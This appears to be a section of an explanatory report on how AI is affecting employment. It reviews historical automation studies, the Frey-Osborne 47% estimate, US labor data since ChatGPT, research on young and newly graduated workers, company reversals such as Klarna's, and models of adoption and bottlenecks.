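Jobs can also disappear in one place well before new ones appear in another. Esposito and Zhang looked for this pattern in American firms as computers spread. From 1982 to 1998, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. These totals don't show that computers were responsible. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, so new firms would account for much of job growth in any period.

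Esposito and Zhang's comparison of 84 industries is more informative. They scored each industry by how closely its workers' occupations in 1980 matched the automation patents of that decade, then compared industries one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between an average industry and a fairly exposed one. By 1982, firms that existed before 1977 had lost about 5 percentage points more employment in the more exposed industry, measured against the industry's 1978 size. Newer firms had added only 0.8 points more there than in the less exposed industry.

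By 1998, the extra loss at the older firms was 9.4 points and the extra gain at the newer ones was 5.9 points. Both estimates are smaller than a reasonable margin of error, so the early losses are much better established than the gains that may have followed. The early losses aren't conclusive either, because 1982 was the low point of a deep recession, which could have hit the exposed industries harder.

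If the pattern is real, someone counting jobs at established firms in 1982 would have seen the job losses and little of the growth. But a forecaster can't assume that new firms will always make up the losses, since they had not fully done so even in the 1998 estimates.

Using eight decades of census job titles, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that roughly 60% of Americans working in 2018 had a job title that did not exist in 1940. Esposito and Zhang put the share among professionals at 74%. At a constant rate, the 60% figure implies that about 11% of employment moved into new titles each decade.

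The pace in any single decade is much less certain. In Autor and colleagues' data, 3.8% of work in 1990 was in job titles added during the 1980s, and 11.4% of work in 2000 was in titles added during the 1990s. An earlier study by Lin, which used different lists of titles, found 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000, so the share of new work rose in one study and fell in the other. Some new titles are also just new names for old jobs. Deming and colleagues suspect that some of the growth in managers came from employers relabelling office supervisors.

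New job titles are hard to include in a forecast. A forecaster can list the tasks of existing occupations and estimate how many a machine could do, but nobody in 1940 could have listed the tasks of a software developer. If new kinds of work keep appearing at roughly the same rate as before, forecasts that add up the threatened jobs will therefore tend to overstate the total loss. They can still be right about the people in those jobs, who may not get the new work.

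### The 47% estimate

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They scored occupations by how easily computers could take over the work. Bessen gives their time frame as the next decade or so. Deming and colleagues count more than 14,000 citations of the 2017 journal version.

The estimate was about what computers could do, like an AI exposure score or the estimate of how many jobs people could do from home. Many people read it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would soon disappear. That reading had some basis. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) quotes Frey and Osborne as writing that the high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

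The historical record would have been a useful check. Farming's share of American employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade during one of the largest changes in the history of work. A loss of 47 points over two decades would have been nearly six times as fast, and over one decade almost twelve times as fast. That was possible, but anyone expecting it needed strong evidence that employers would replace workers far faster than they ever had before.

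The predicted job losses did not happen. The American economy added more than 19 million jobs between 2013 and 2023. The National Academies point to accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, all of which Frey and Osborne had rated at least 97% likely to be computerised. Employment in these services grew by 19% in the seven years after their study was published in 2017, and doubled between 1990 and 2024.

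That example is less decisive than it looks, because the figures appear to count everyone who works at firms selling these services, whatever their occupation, and leave out bookkeepers employed by other kinds of business. According to Deming and colleagues, back-office clerks who handle finance, billing and information fell from 2% of American jobs in 1990 to 1.1% in 2024. Some of that work may have moved to specialist firms, but the number of clerks doing it has clearly not kept pace with the economy.

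The estimate was badly wrong as a forecast of total job losses, but it could still have been useful for predicting which occupations would shrink. To test that, we would have to compare employment growth across all the occupations Frey and Osborne scored, because one occupation growing or shrinking isn't enough evidence.

In 2015, Bessen cited bank tellers as evidence against the idea that nearly half of all jobs were about to disappear. The broader argument, that automating tasks need not cause mass unemployment, held up over the following decade, but the example did not, because the number of full-time tellers fell by 38% between 2013 and 2023.

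## What has happened to work since generative AI arrived?

Deming and colleagues thought 2022 was too early for ChatGPT to have changed the mix of jobs. Four years after ChatGPT's release, most national labor figures for the United States still look ordinary. But young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI have fared worse than other workers, and economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

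### The national figures

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% (December 2025) | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| New claims for unemployment benefit, four-week average | 250,750 (June 2023) | 194,000 (November 2026) |
| Job openings rate | 7.5% (March 2022) | 4.6% (October 2026) |

The unemployment rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) and Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The figures on benefit claims come from Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026), and those on job openings from Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

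A forecast in November 2022 that US unemployment would stay at about 3.6% would have been off by less than half a percentage point. Layoffs are rare. In the last full week of November 2026, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026).

Hiring is much weaker. Wiseman (2026) reports in *The number of Americans applying for jobless aid slips to 203,000* that employers added an average of 491,000 jobs a month in 2021 and 2022, 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, and only 9,700 in 2025, the worst year outside a recession since 2002. Wiseman puts the average for the first part of 2026 at 61,000. In October 2026 employers hired at a rate of 3.4% and laid people off at a rate of 1%. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, which favors people who already have jobs over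 those looking for one. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefit claims dipped slightly last week as layoffs remain low* that the number of people out of work for more than six months had reached a five-year high by October.

A single month of jobs data is a poor guide. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A month earlier, the government had added 84,000 jobs to its figures for August and September. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so the gap of about 96,000 between the forecast and the result was within the range of noise.

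Economists also read the weak hiring in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", because employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the previous year, which Wiseman attributes to retirement and tighter immigration policy. But employers also seem to want fewer new workers. If a shortage of workers were the whole explanation, pay should be rising quickly and people should be confident about changing jobs. Instead, hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and the share of workers quitting each month had slipped to 2.1%.

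Productivity has grown steadily:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (%) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.2 |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The annual figures come from CME Group, and the last two from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. A headline about the third quarter alone could give a more exciting impression, since productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, up from 1.4% the quarter before (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

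Productivity growth of just over 2% is faster than the average of about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. That could be an early effect of AI, but productivity was already growing at 2% in 2023, when fewer than one firm in twenty was using AI to produce goods or services. If firms are now spending a lot of time reorganising around AI, the productivity J-curve would make measured growth too low.

An October 2025 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release with changes after earlier technologies arrived. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had over the same length of time in the early years of the internet. Some of the change had also begun in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A forecaster who had expected the mix to keep changing at roughly its usual pace would have done well for nearly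 three years.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Churn figures can't show a change that affects only one age group, because 23-year-old and 53-year-old programmers count as the same occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looks at age directly. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025. It divides occupations into five groups, ranked by AI exposure.

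In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. Employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%. In less exposed jobs, young workers did about as well as older ones.

The exposed occupations could have grown overall despite these figures. Suppose an occupation has 100 young workers and 900 older ones. If the young group shrinks by 6% and the older group grows by 7.5%, it ends up with about 1,062 workers, 6% more than before. The people already in the occupation are doing well and those trying to enter it are not, which is the reverse of what happened to telephone operators.

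Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main estimate compares people working at the same firm in the same month. If higher interest rates make a firm stop hiring altogether, its young workers are affected equally whether or not their occupations are exposed to AI, so the comparison removes that effect. With this control, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 15 log points relative to the least exposed fifth. The researchers report this as a 16% drop, but 15 log points is a fall of about 14%. The estimates for older age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

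Several other results make it more likely that AI is a cause. The researchers used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew where AI was most often a helper. The pattern remained when they left out technology firms or jobs that people can do from home. AI exposure also didn't predict young people's employment in earlier years, including during the job losses of 2020.

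The drop began in late 2022 and early 2023, when hardly any firms had adopted the technology, so some of the early drop may have another cause. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting, and that it had served as a scapegoat. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't rule out every other cause, because a software company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would later cut them and keep its receptionists even without AI.

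More recent data suggest that the gap has lasted. Revelio Labs, which tracks employment through online profiles, repeats the same analysis every month. According to Esposito and Zhang, the gap in its data was 20% for the youngest workers by August 2026 and 7% for workers of all ages. Job postings in the most exposed occupations were 29% below those in the least exposed. The two datasets cover different people, so the difference between 16% and 20% may not mean the gap has grown, but there is no sign of young workers catching up.

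### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau's research centre, tracked graduates by major. It found that new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had an initial drop of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any change in pay, while the Census Bureau found that graduates from exposed majors earn less. The two results can both be right, because wages within each occupation can stay the same while more graduates end up in lower-paid occupations. Payroll records show what a junior programmer earns, but the Census Bureau's results also include the computer science graduate who couldn't get a programming job and went to work in a shop.

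The economist Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues followed Canadians who had graduated in a recession and found that they earned about 9% less at first but caught up after roughly ten years. If a weak spell of hiring caused the present drop, that is a reasonable precedent, and earnings should eventually catch up again. If AI has removed the junior jobs in which graduates used to learn, there is less reason to expect a recovery.

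Fairlie and Wu (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Young graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in these months than in the rest of the year, so the researchers compared that summer with the four before it. They also compared the group with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

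Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among the class of 2026 over earlier summers, though Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had said he was worried that the class could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. They also found no significant rise relative to either comparison group. They still found no significant increase after adding graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which raised the rate by nearly two points.

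This result can be consistent with the Census Bureau's, because a large effect on some graduates can be hard to see in a survey of all of them. Suppose a fifth of graduates studied an exposed subject and their employment falls by 5 points. Across all graduates, the fall is 1 point. Suppose also that the household survey reaches 1,500 recent graduates each summer who are working or looking for work, and 7% of them are unemployed. The measured rate could easily differ by 1.8 points between two summers by chance, so a 1-point rise would probably go unnoticed. The unemployment rate also doesn't rise when a graduate settles for a job in a shop, because that graduate counts as employed.

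Fairlie and Wu also asked whether 2026 was worse than 2022 to 2025. If young people's prospects had been getting worse since 2023, their baseline would already include part of the decline. They acknowledge that the pandemic makes it hard to choose a base year.

There is some evidence that unemployment was higher in 2026 in occupations that people can do remotely. Firms may be reluctant to take on beginners whom they can't train in person, or may hire cheaper remote workers abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results held when they excluded remote jobs, so remote work can't easily account for the whole gap among young workers.

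Other recent research is just as divided. Fairlie and Wu list four studies from 2026 that found sizeable declines in exposed occupations and four that found limited effects or another explanation.

### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise without any extra layoffs. In a simple model, the unemployment rate settles at

share of workers who lose a job each month ÷ (that share + share of unemployed people who find a job each month)

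If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at 3.8% and the average search lasts four months. If only 20% find a job each month, unemployment settles at 4.8% and the average search lasts five months, even though layoffs have not increased.

Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among young workers, as the economist Barış Kaymak (2026) showed in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster than before.

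This fits both the national picture of few layoffs and little hiring and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that older workers have kept their jobs. It also means that jobless claims, which economists watch as an early warning, are a poor way to detect an effect of AI, because people who never get a first job can't file them.

The household survey may also miss some of these people. It assigns unemployed people the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any exposed occupation. A comparison between occupations would then understate the problem for new entrants.

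### Are 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if growth had continued as before the pandemic. The country has about 31.9 million, and would have about 33.4 million if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported the difference of 1.5 million, which the researchers attributed to employers not hiring people rather than laying them off.

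The result depends on the baseline. The table recalculates the gap for several others.

| Baseline | Expected jobs (millions) | Missing jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 level, then growth at the same rate as all other jobs | 33.8 | 1.9 |
| The 2005–19 path | 33.4 | 1.5 |
| The same path, 0.25 points a year slower after 2019 | 32.8 | 0.9 |
| April 2023 level | 32.6 | 0.7 |
| The same path, 0.5 points a year slower after 2019 | 32.3 | 0.4 |
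| The same path, 0.65 points a year slower after 2019 | 31.9 | 0.0 |

The slower paths run for seven years from 2019, and the top row assumes the country had about 155 million payroll jobs in April 2023. Changing the assumed growth rate by about two thirds of a percentage point is enough to remove the whole gap.

There is a case for assuming slower growth, because the American workforce grew between 2005 and 2019 but has shrunk over the past year. A trend from the earlier period will therefore tend to be too high for almost any kind of job. But a smaller workforce doesn't explain why white-collar work lost 700,000 jobs after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, growing about 1% a year.

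The 700,000 figure is more solid than the 1.5 million because it doesn't rely on a trend. But it starts from April 2023, just after a hiring boom, and any comparison with a high point will show a fall.

The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. The end of the hiring spree can explain only part of their gap. If firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, white-collar employment would have risen above its trend and then reverted to it. It wouldn't normally have fallen to 1.5 million below the trend. For that to happen, firms would have had to cut too many jobs, or the trend itself would have had to become flatter, which higher interest rates or AI could have caused.

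There are some recent signs of recovery. Professional and business services, an industry group with many white-collar jobs, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Irwin reported that job openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which both include a lot of work that AI might do. Professional and business services also includes cleaning and security staff, so some of these are not desk jobs.

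Even if all 269,000 jobs had been white-collar, the shortfall could still have grown, because a path that rises by 1% a year from 33.4 million adds about 330,000 jobs a year. White-collar employment may therefore be returning to its old growth rate without getting closer to its old trend.

The share of job postings for entry-level workers has also fallen in industries that use a lot of AI. In the year to June 2026, it was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in those industries, while it hardly changed across the wider economy. This comparison doesn't depend on the 2005 to 2019 trend.

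### Where researchers have found no effect

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had started using AI chatbots with similar people who hadn't. According to Esposito and Zhang, the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption.

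Workers in the survey reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. If that is right, a large effect on their pay or hours would be surprising. The result is good evidence about how the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 affected people who already had a job, but weaker evidence about people whom firms never hired, or about AI agents that can do a day's work on their own. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect AI had on a whole occupation at once.

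Esposito and Zhang looked for an effect on American industries, using official records of jobs gained and lost at workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. Across 72 industries, workplaces that had existed before ChatGPT had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. Older workplaces as a group always shrink as some of them close, and the pace was no faster than from 2019 to 2022. New workplaces more than replaced the lost jobs.

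In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than the average, the loss was 14.7%, which is 1.1 points more than the average. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could plausibly range from 4.8 points more loss to 2.6 points less. The data show no clear effect but don't rule out a fairly large one.

Industry totals are also poorly suited to detecting what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If young people in exposed jobs make up 4% of an industry's staff and their number falls by 14%, the industry's total employment falls by less than 0.6%, which is too small to detect with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points.

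In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a sudden improvement in AI would have cut paid hours by about 4.6% at once, which the payroll figures rule out. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours dip by only about 0.2% before recovering. They point out that this dip would be indistinguishable from no effect in the payroll data. Forecasts of little change and of slow change would therefore both have been right so far.

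Past job losses from automation have come mostly in recessions, and the United States has not had one since ChatGPT appeared. This may partly explain why payroll figures show little disruption.

Some new work may also be appearing. Esposito and Zhang cite one study that found over 10% more new firms in industries where AI can help people start a business, and another that found about 20% more start-ups in industries with more tasks exposed to AI. In the official data, though, business openings don't yet add more jobs in exposed industries than elsewhere. Many of the new businesses may have no employees, or may close before they hire anyone.

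### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

Almost all of these studies have to deal with the fact that ChatGPT arrived while interest rates were rising and firms that had hired heavily after the lockdowns were finding that they had too many staff. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. This made it more expensive to fund projects that pay off years later, which is much of what software companies do.

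The job openings rate peaked in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the decline, though it could have made it longer or deeper for some workers. Interest rates are also still a possible explanation. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the latest slowdown to elevated rates and inflation, and Wiseman blamed the poor hiring of 2025 on rates and erratic trade policy.

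The studies handle these rival causes with different comparisons, and each comparison has a weak point.

| Study | Comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm | Firms cutting back one kind of job for other reasons |
| Kaymak | More and less exposed occupations | Rates or past overhiring affecting exposed occupations more |
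| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | White-collar jobs and their own past trend | Anything else that changed after 2019 |
| Fairlie and Wu | New graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | Effects already present before 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't | Effects on everyone in an occupation |
| Esposito and Zhang | More and less exposed industries in the same sector | Effects too small or too concentrated to show up |

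Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for interest rates best, but they still caution that factors other than AI may have influenced their results. The Burning Glass estimate, which got the most dramatic headline, does the least to separate the effects of AI from other causes.

Time should help tell the explanations apart. If high interest rates and overhiring caused the gap for young workers, it should narrow as firms finish adjusting and rates come down. If AI caused it, the gap should persist or widen, and spread to older workers as the technology improves. Revelio's figures for August 2026 fit the AI explanation better, while the rise in white-collar openings in October fits the other. One month of openings is much weaker evidence than a gap that has lasted three years, and the two are compatible, since firms could fill those openings with experienced people.

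### Companies that changed their minds

A company that replaces staff with AI and then rehires them looks like the clearest case of a return to the status quo. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents.

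In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again, for remote jobs with flexible hours, so that customers could always speak to a human. News reports treated this as a retreat from AI.

Klarna went back to offering human service to everyone who wanted it, but this was a small retreat. The assistant still handled most of the chats, and by late 2025 Klarna estimated that it was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it launched. The company's total workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to roughly 3,000 in the autumn of 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left.

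Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed more completely, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union disputed this, saying calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the roles, and let the workers keep their jobs.

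The bank misjudged its own demand, which it could check within weeks by looking at the queue of callers. Klarna's mistake took more than a year to become clear, because poor answers to customers do damage slowly. Firms that cut junior staff may take even longer to learn whether they made a mistake, since a shortage of experienced people would appear only when the missing juniors would have been promoted.

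Two companies can't provide a base rate for rehiring. Reversals make good stories, while a company that replaces 50 people and never needs them back has no reason to announce it. Working out how often firms rehire would require tracking every company that cut jobs because of AI. Even a list of those companies would be unreliable, because some employers probably blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If such a firm later hires again, that shows business has picked up but doesn't show whether the AI worked.

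The two cases suggest that a reversal is more likely when a company can quickly see that service has got worse and can easily find workers to restore it. They also show why a forecaster needs to ask exactly what has returned. Klarna's customers can talk to people again, but its workforce is nowhere near back to 5,500.

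## What could make AI an exception to the historical pattern?

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and even powerful technologies have usually changed the mix of occupations slowly. People who expect AI to break this pattern point out that workers are adopting it faster than they adopted earlier tools, and that firms seem to have to reorganise less before they benefit from it. They also argue that AI can learn almost any desk work and may speed up the research that improves it.

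### Quick uptake, light use

In October 1984, US government interviewers began asking people whether they used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about AI for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be IBM's personal computer (PC) in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022.

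| Technology | Years since launch | Adults using it (%) | Workers using it for their job (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | 20 | no figure |
| AI, late 2024 | 2 | 39.6 | 26.5 |
| PCs, 1984 | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| AI, August 2026 | nearly 4 | 60.8 | 40.5 |
| Internet, 2002 | 7 | 60 | no figure |

According to the August 2026 figures from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the same survey, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took.

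In 2024, AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work, which was 34% for AI and 5% for PCs. At work the two were about level. The start dates also matter. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the PC look much slower. (The researchers chose their dates partly from ChatGPT's answers.)

Early PCs were expensive, while many AI products are free. People will try a free tool for a small gain, so equal rates of use don't imply that AI and PCs bring equal benefits.

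Most people who use AI at work use it lightly. In August 2026 AI use took up 5.3% of all American work hours and saved 2.1%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, the average user spent 13% of the week with AI, or about five hours out of 40, and saved 5.2%, or about two hours. In late 2024 the average user saved 5.4%. The national saving grew because more people were using AI, while the saving per user hardly changed even though the models had improved greatly.

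That comparison has two weaknesses. Newer users are probably lighter users, which could hide growing savings among people who started early. The researchers have also revised their series, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) now puts work use in August 2024 at 33%, well above the original estimate for that autumn.

AI use at work may even have fallen. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that 45.2% of workers were using AI in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025. By August the figure was back to 40.5%. With about 3,500 workers in each round, random sampling would rarely move the result by more than about 2.5 points, so the fall is probably more than noise, but it could still come from summer holidays or a slightly different mix of respondents.

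In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. They describe current use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But a majority of the people who do a task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and that share doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

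*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that it had no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The adoption figures therefore show that AI spreads quickly as a personal tool. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly firms reorganise work around it, just as electricity's share of factory power in 1919 was weak evidence of how many factories had changed their layout. Reorganising work ought to change how people collaborate. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but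 most notice no change in how they collaborate.

There is some reason to expect AI use to deepen. Bick and colleagues found that workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and that people in jobs where AI use is likely also use it more outside work. If the main obstacle is learning to use AI at all, people who have done so can easily extend it to other tasks.

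### Less to rebuild

Electric motors delivered their full benefits only after firms had rebuilt their factories around them. An AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps on a computer by itself, can often work with the software, files and written instructions a firm already has. Firms don't redesign the office before hiring an accountant, and they might need as little preparation to use an agent.

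Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly through subscriptions. Unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm had hardly increased its capital per worker. This could mean that AI needs less investment than electricity did, or that firms are still at the stage of the Connecticut mill that put motors in its basement, which was also cheap and changed little about the work on the floors above.

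The best-known case for expecting slow change comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains it, each advance has to pass through four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build a product with it, people and firms adopt the product, and organisations adapt their procedures, laws and norms. The last stage depends on institutions, so a better model doesn't automatically speed it up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

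In a 2025 talk summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan argued that AI's effects would come slowly even if it turned out to be transformative.

Managers have their own reasons to be slow to replace workers with AI. A manager who replaces ten people with software takes the blame for its mistakes and ends up running a smaller department, while most of the savings go to the owners. Many managers also don't want to sack colleagues they like. Habits about who signs documents, who attends meetings and whose approval is needed can outlast the reasons for them, because nobody gains much by being the first to drop one.

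The survey data show signs of these obstacles. A common measure of AI exposure predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle confidential records. Workers in some less likely jobs use AI at about twice the predicted rate, including special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%). Bick and colleagues think workers' freedom to decide how they do their jobs explains much of this.

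Management also seems to help explain why AI use differs between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI use in Europe and the United States and found large gaps, even though the same models are on sale in nearly all these countries. Differences in the workforce and the mix of firms explained an important share of the gaps, but use was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

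One weakness of the "normal technology" account is that much of the work of reorganising an office is desk work, such as writing down procedures, moving data between systems and testing the result. An AI agent can do some of this, whereas a motor couldn't redraw a factory's floor plan. Agents could therefore shorten the slow stage a good deal, but we can't estimate how much from the earlier technologies on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their timescale. People would still have to agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong.

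New firms also have no old procedures to change. A start-up that builds its work around agents could take customers from an established company whose managers still prefer the old way of working. This would happen faster where customers can switch easily, so I expect existing ways of working to last longer in hospitals and government than in software or marketing.

### Doing the new jobs too

Earlier machines took over some tasks, but people remained better at others. Displaced farm workers moved to factories, and people who would have become telephone operators became typists instead. If AI can learn the new tasks about as quickly as people can, it will be harder for workers to move into other jobs this way.

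In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly AI is improving. They took more than 6,000 tasks, all with a text component, from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does. They collected one or two examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of that work then gave the results over 60,000 ratings. A result passed if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

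Models passed 60% of the time overall. Across job families, the rate ranged from 49.8% in law to 69.0% in the written side of installation and repair work. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 points. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", meaning that AI gets better at nearly everything together instead of mastering one group of tasks after another.

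The study excluded physical work, as well as tasks that AI could do little to speed up according to an earlier screening. The breadth it found is therefore limited to desk work, which is still a much wider range than any earlier machine covered. A typist displaced by software in 1990 could move into customer service, but in 2026 AI can do much of that job too.

The usual reply is that output depends on the slowest necessary step. Suppose a job consists of several tasks, and every unit of output needs all of them. If AI speeds up some of the tasks, then

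increase in output per hour = 1 ÷ (share not automated + share automated ÷ speed-up)

where the shares are shares of the hours the whole job used to take. If AI does 70% of a job ten times as fast, the job takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the old time, so output per hour rises 2.7 times. Making the AI a hundred times faster again adds surprisingly little:

| Share of the work automated | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast |
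|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) made a version of this argument for whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As long as some essential work is hard to improve, it limits growth, and the people who do it become more valuable.

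The formula also helps explain why current savings are small. If the average user spends 13% of working time with AI and saves 5%, the tasks AI helps with would otherwise have taken about 17% of their working time. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the user's output per hour would rise by only about a fifth, so larger gains have to come from using AI for more tasks.

Bottlenecks can create jobs as well as protect them. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, uses online shopping as an example. Retail sales jobs fell by 15% to 20%, but workers had to pack and deliver the online orders. Total employment in shops, warehouses and local delivery rose by 1 million between 2017 and 2024.

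How much protection this gives depends on the formula's assumption that firms can't substitute one task for another. If AI makes written analysis almost free, a firm might commission much more of it and hold fewer meetings. In a common alternative model, each task keeps its share of total costs however cheap it becomes, and output is multiplied by the speed-up raised to the power of the automated share. With 70% of the work automated, an AI that is ten times as fast then multiplies output by 5.0, and one that is a thousand times as fast multiplies it by 126, compared with 3.3 in the table. Real jobs probably lie between the two models, but nobody has measured where for most of them.

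Higher output per hour also doesn't determine how many people keep their jobs. If a firm's output per hour rises to 2.7 times its old level and its customers buy only twice as much, the firm needs 26% fewer hours of work.

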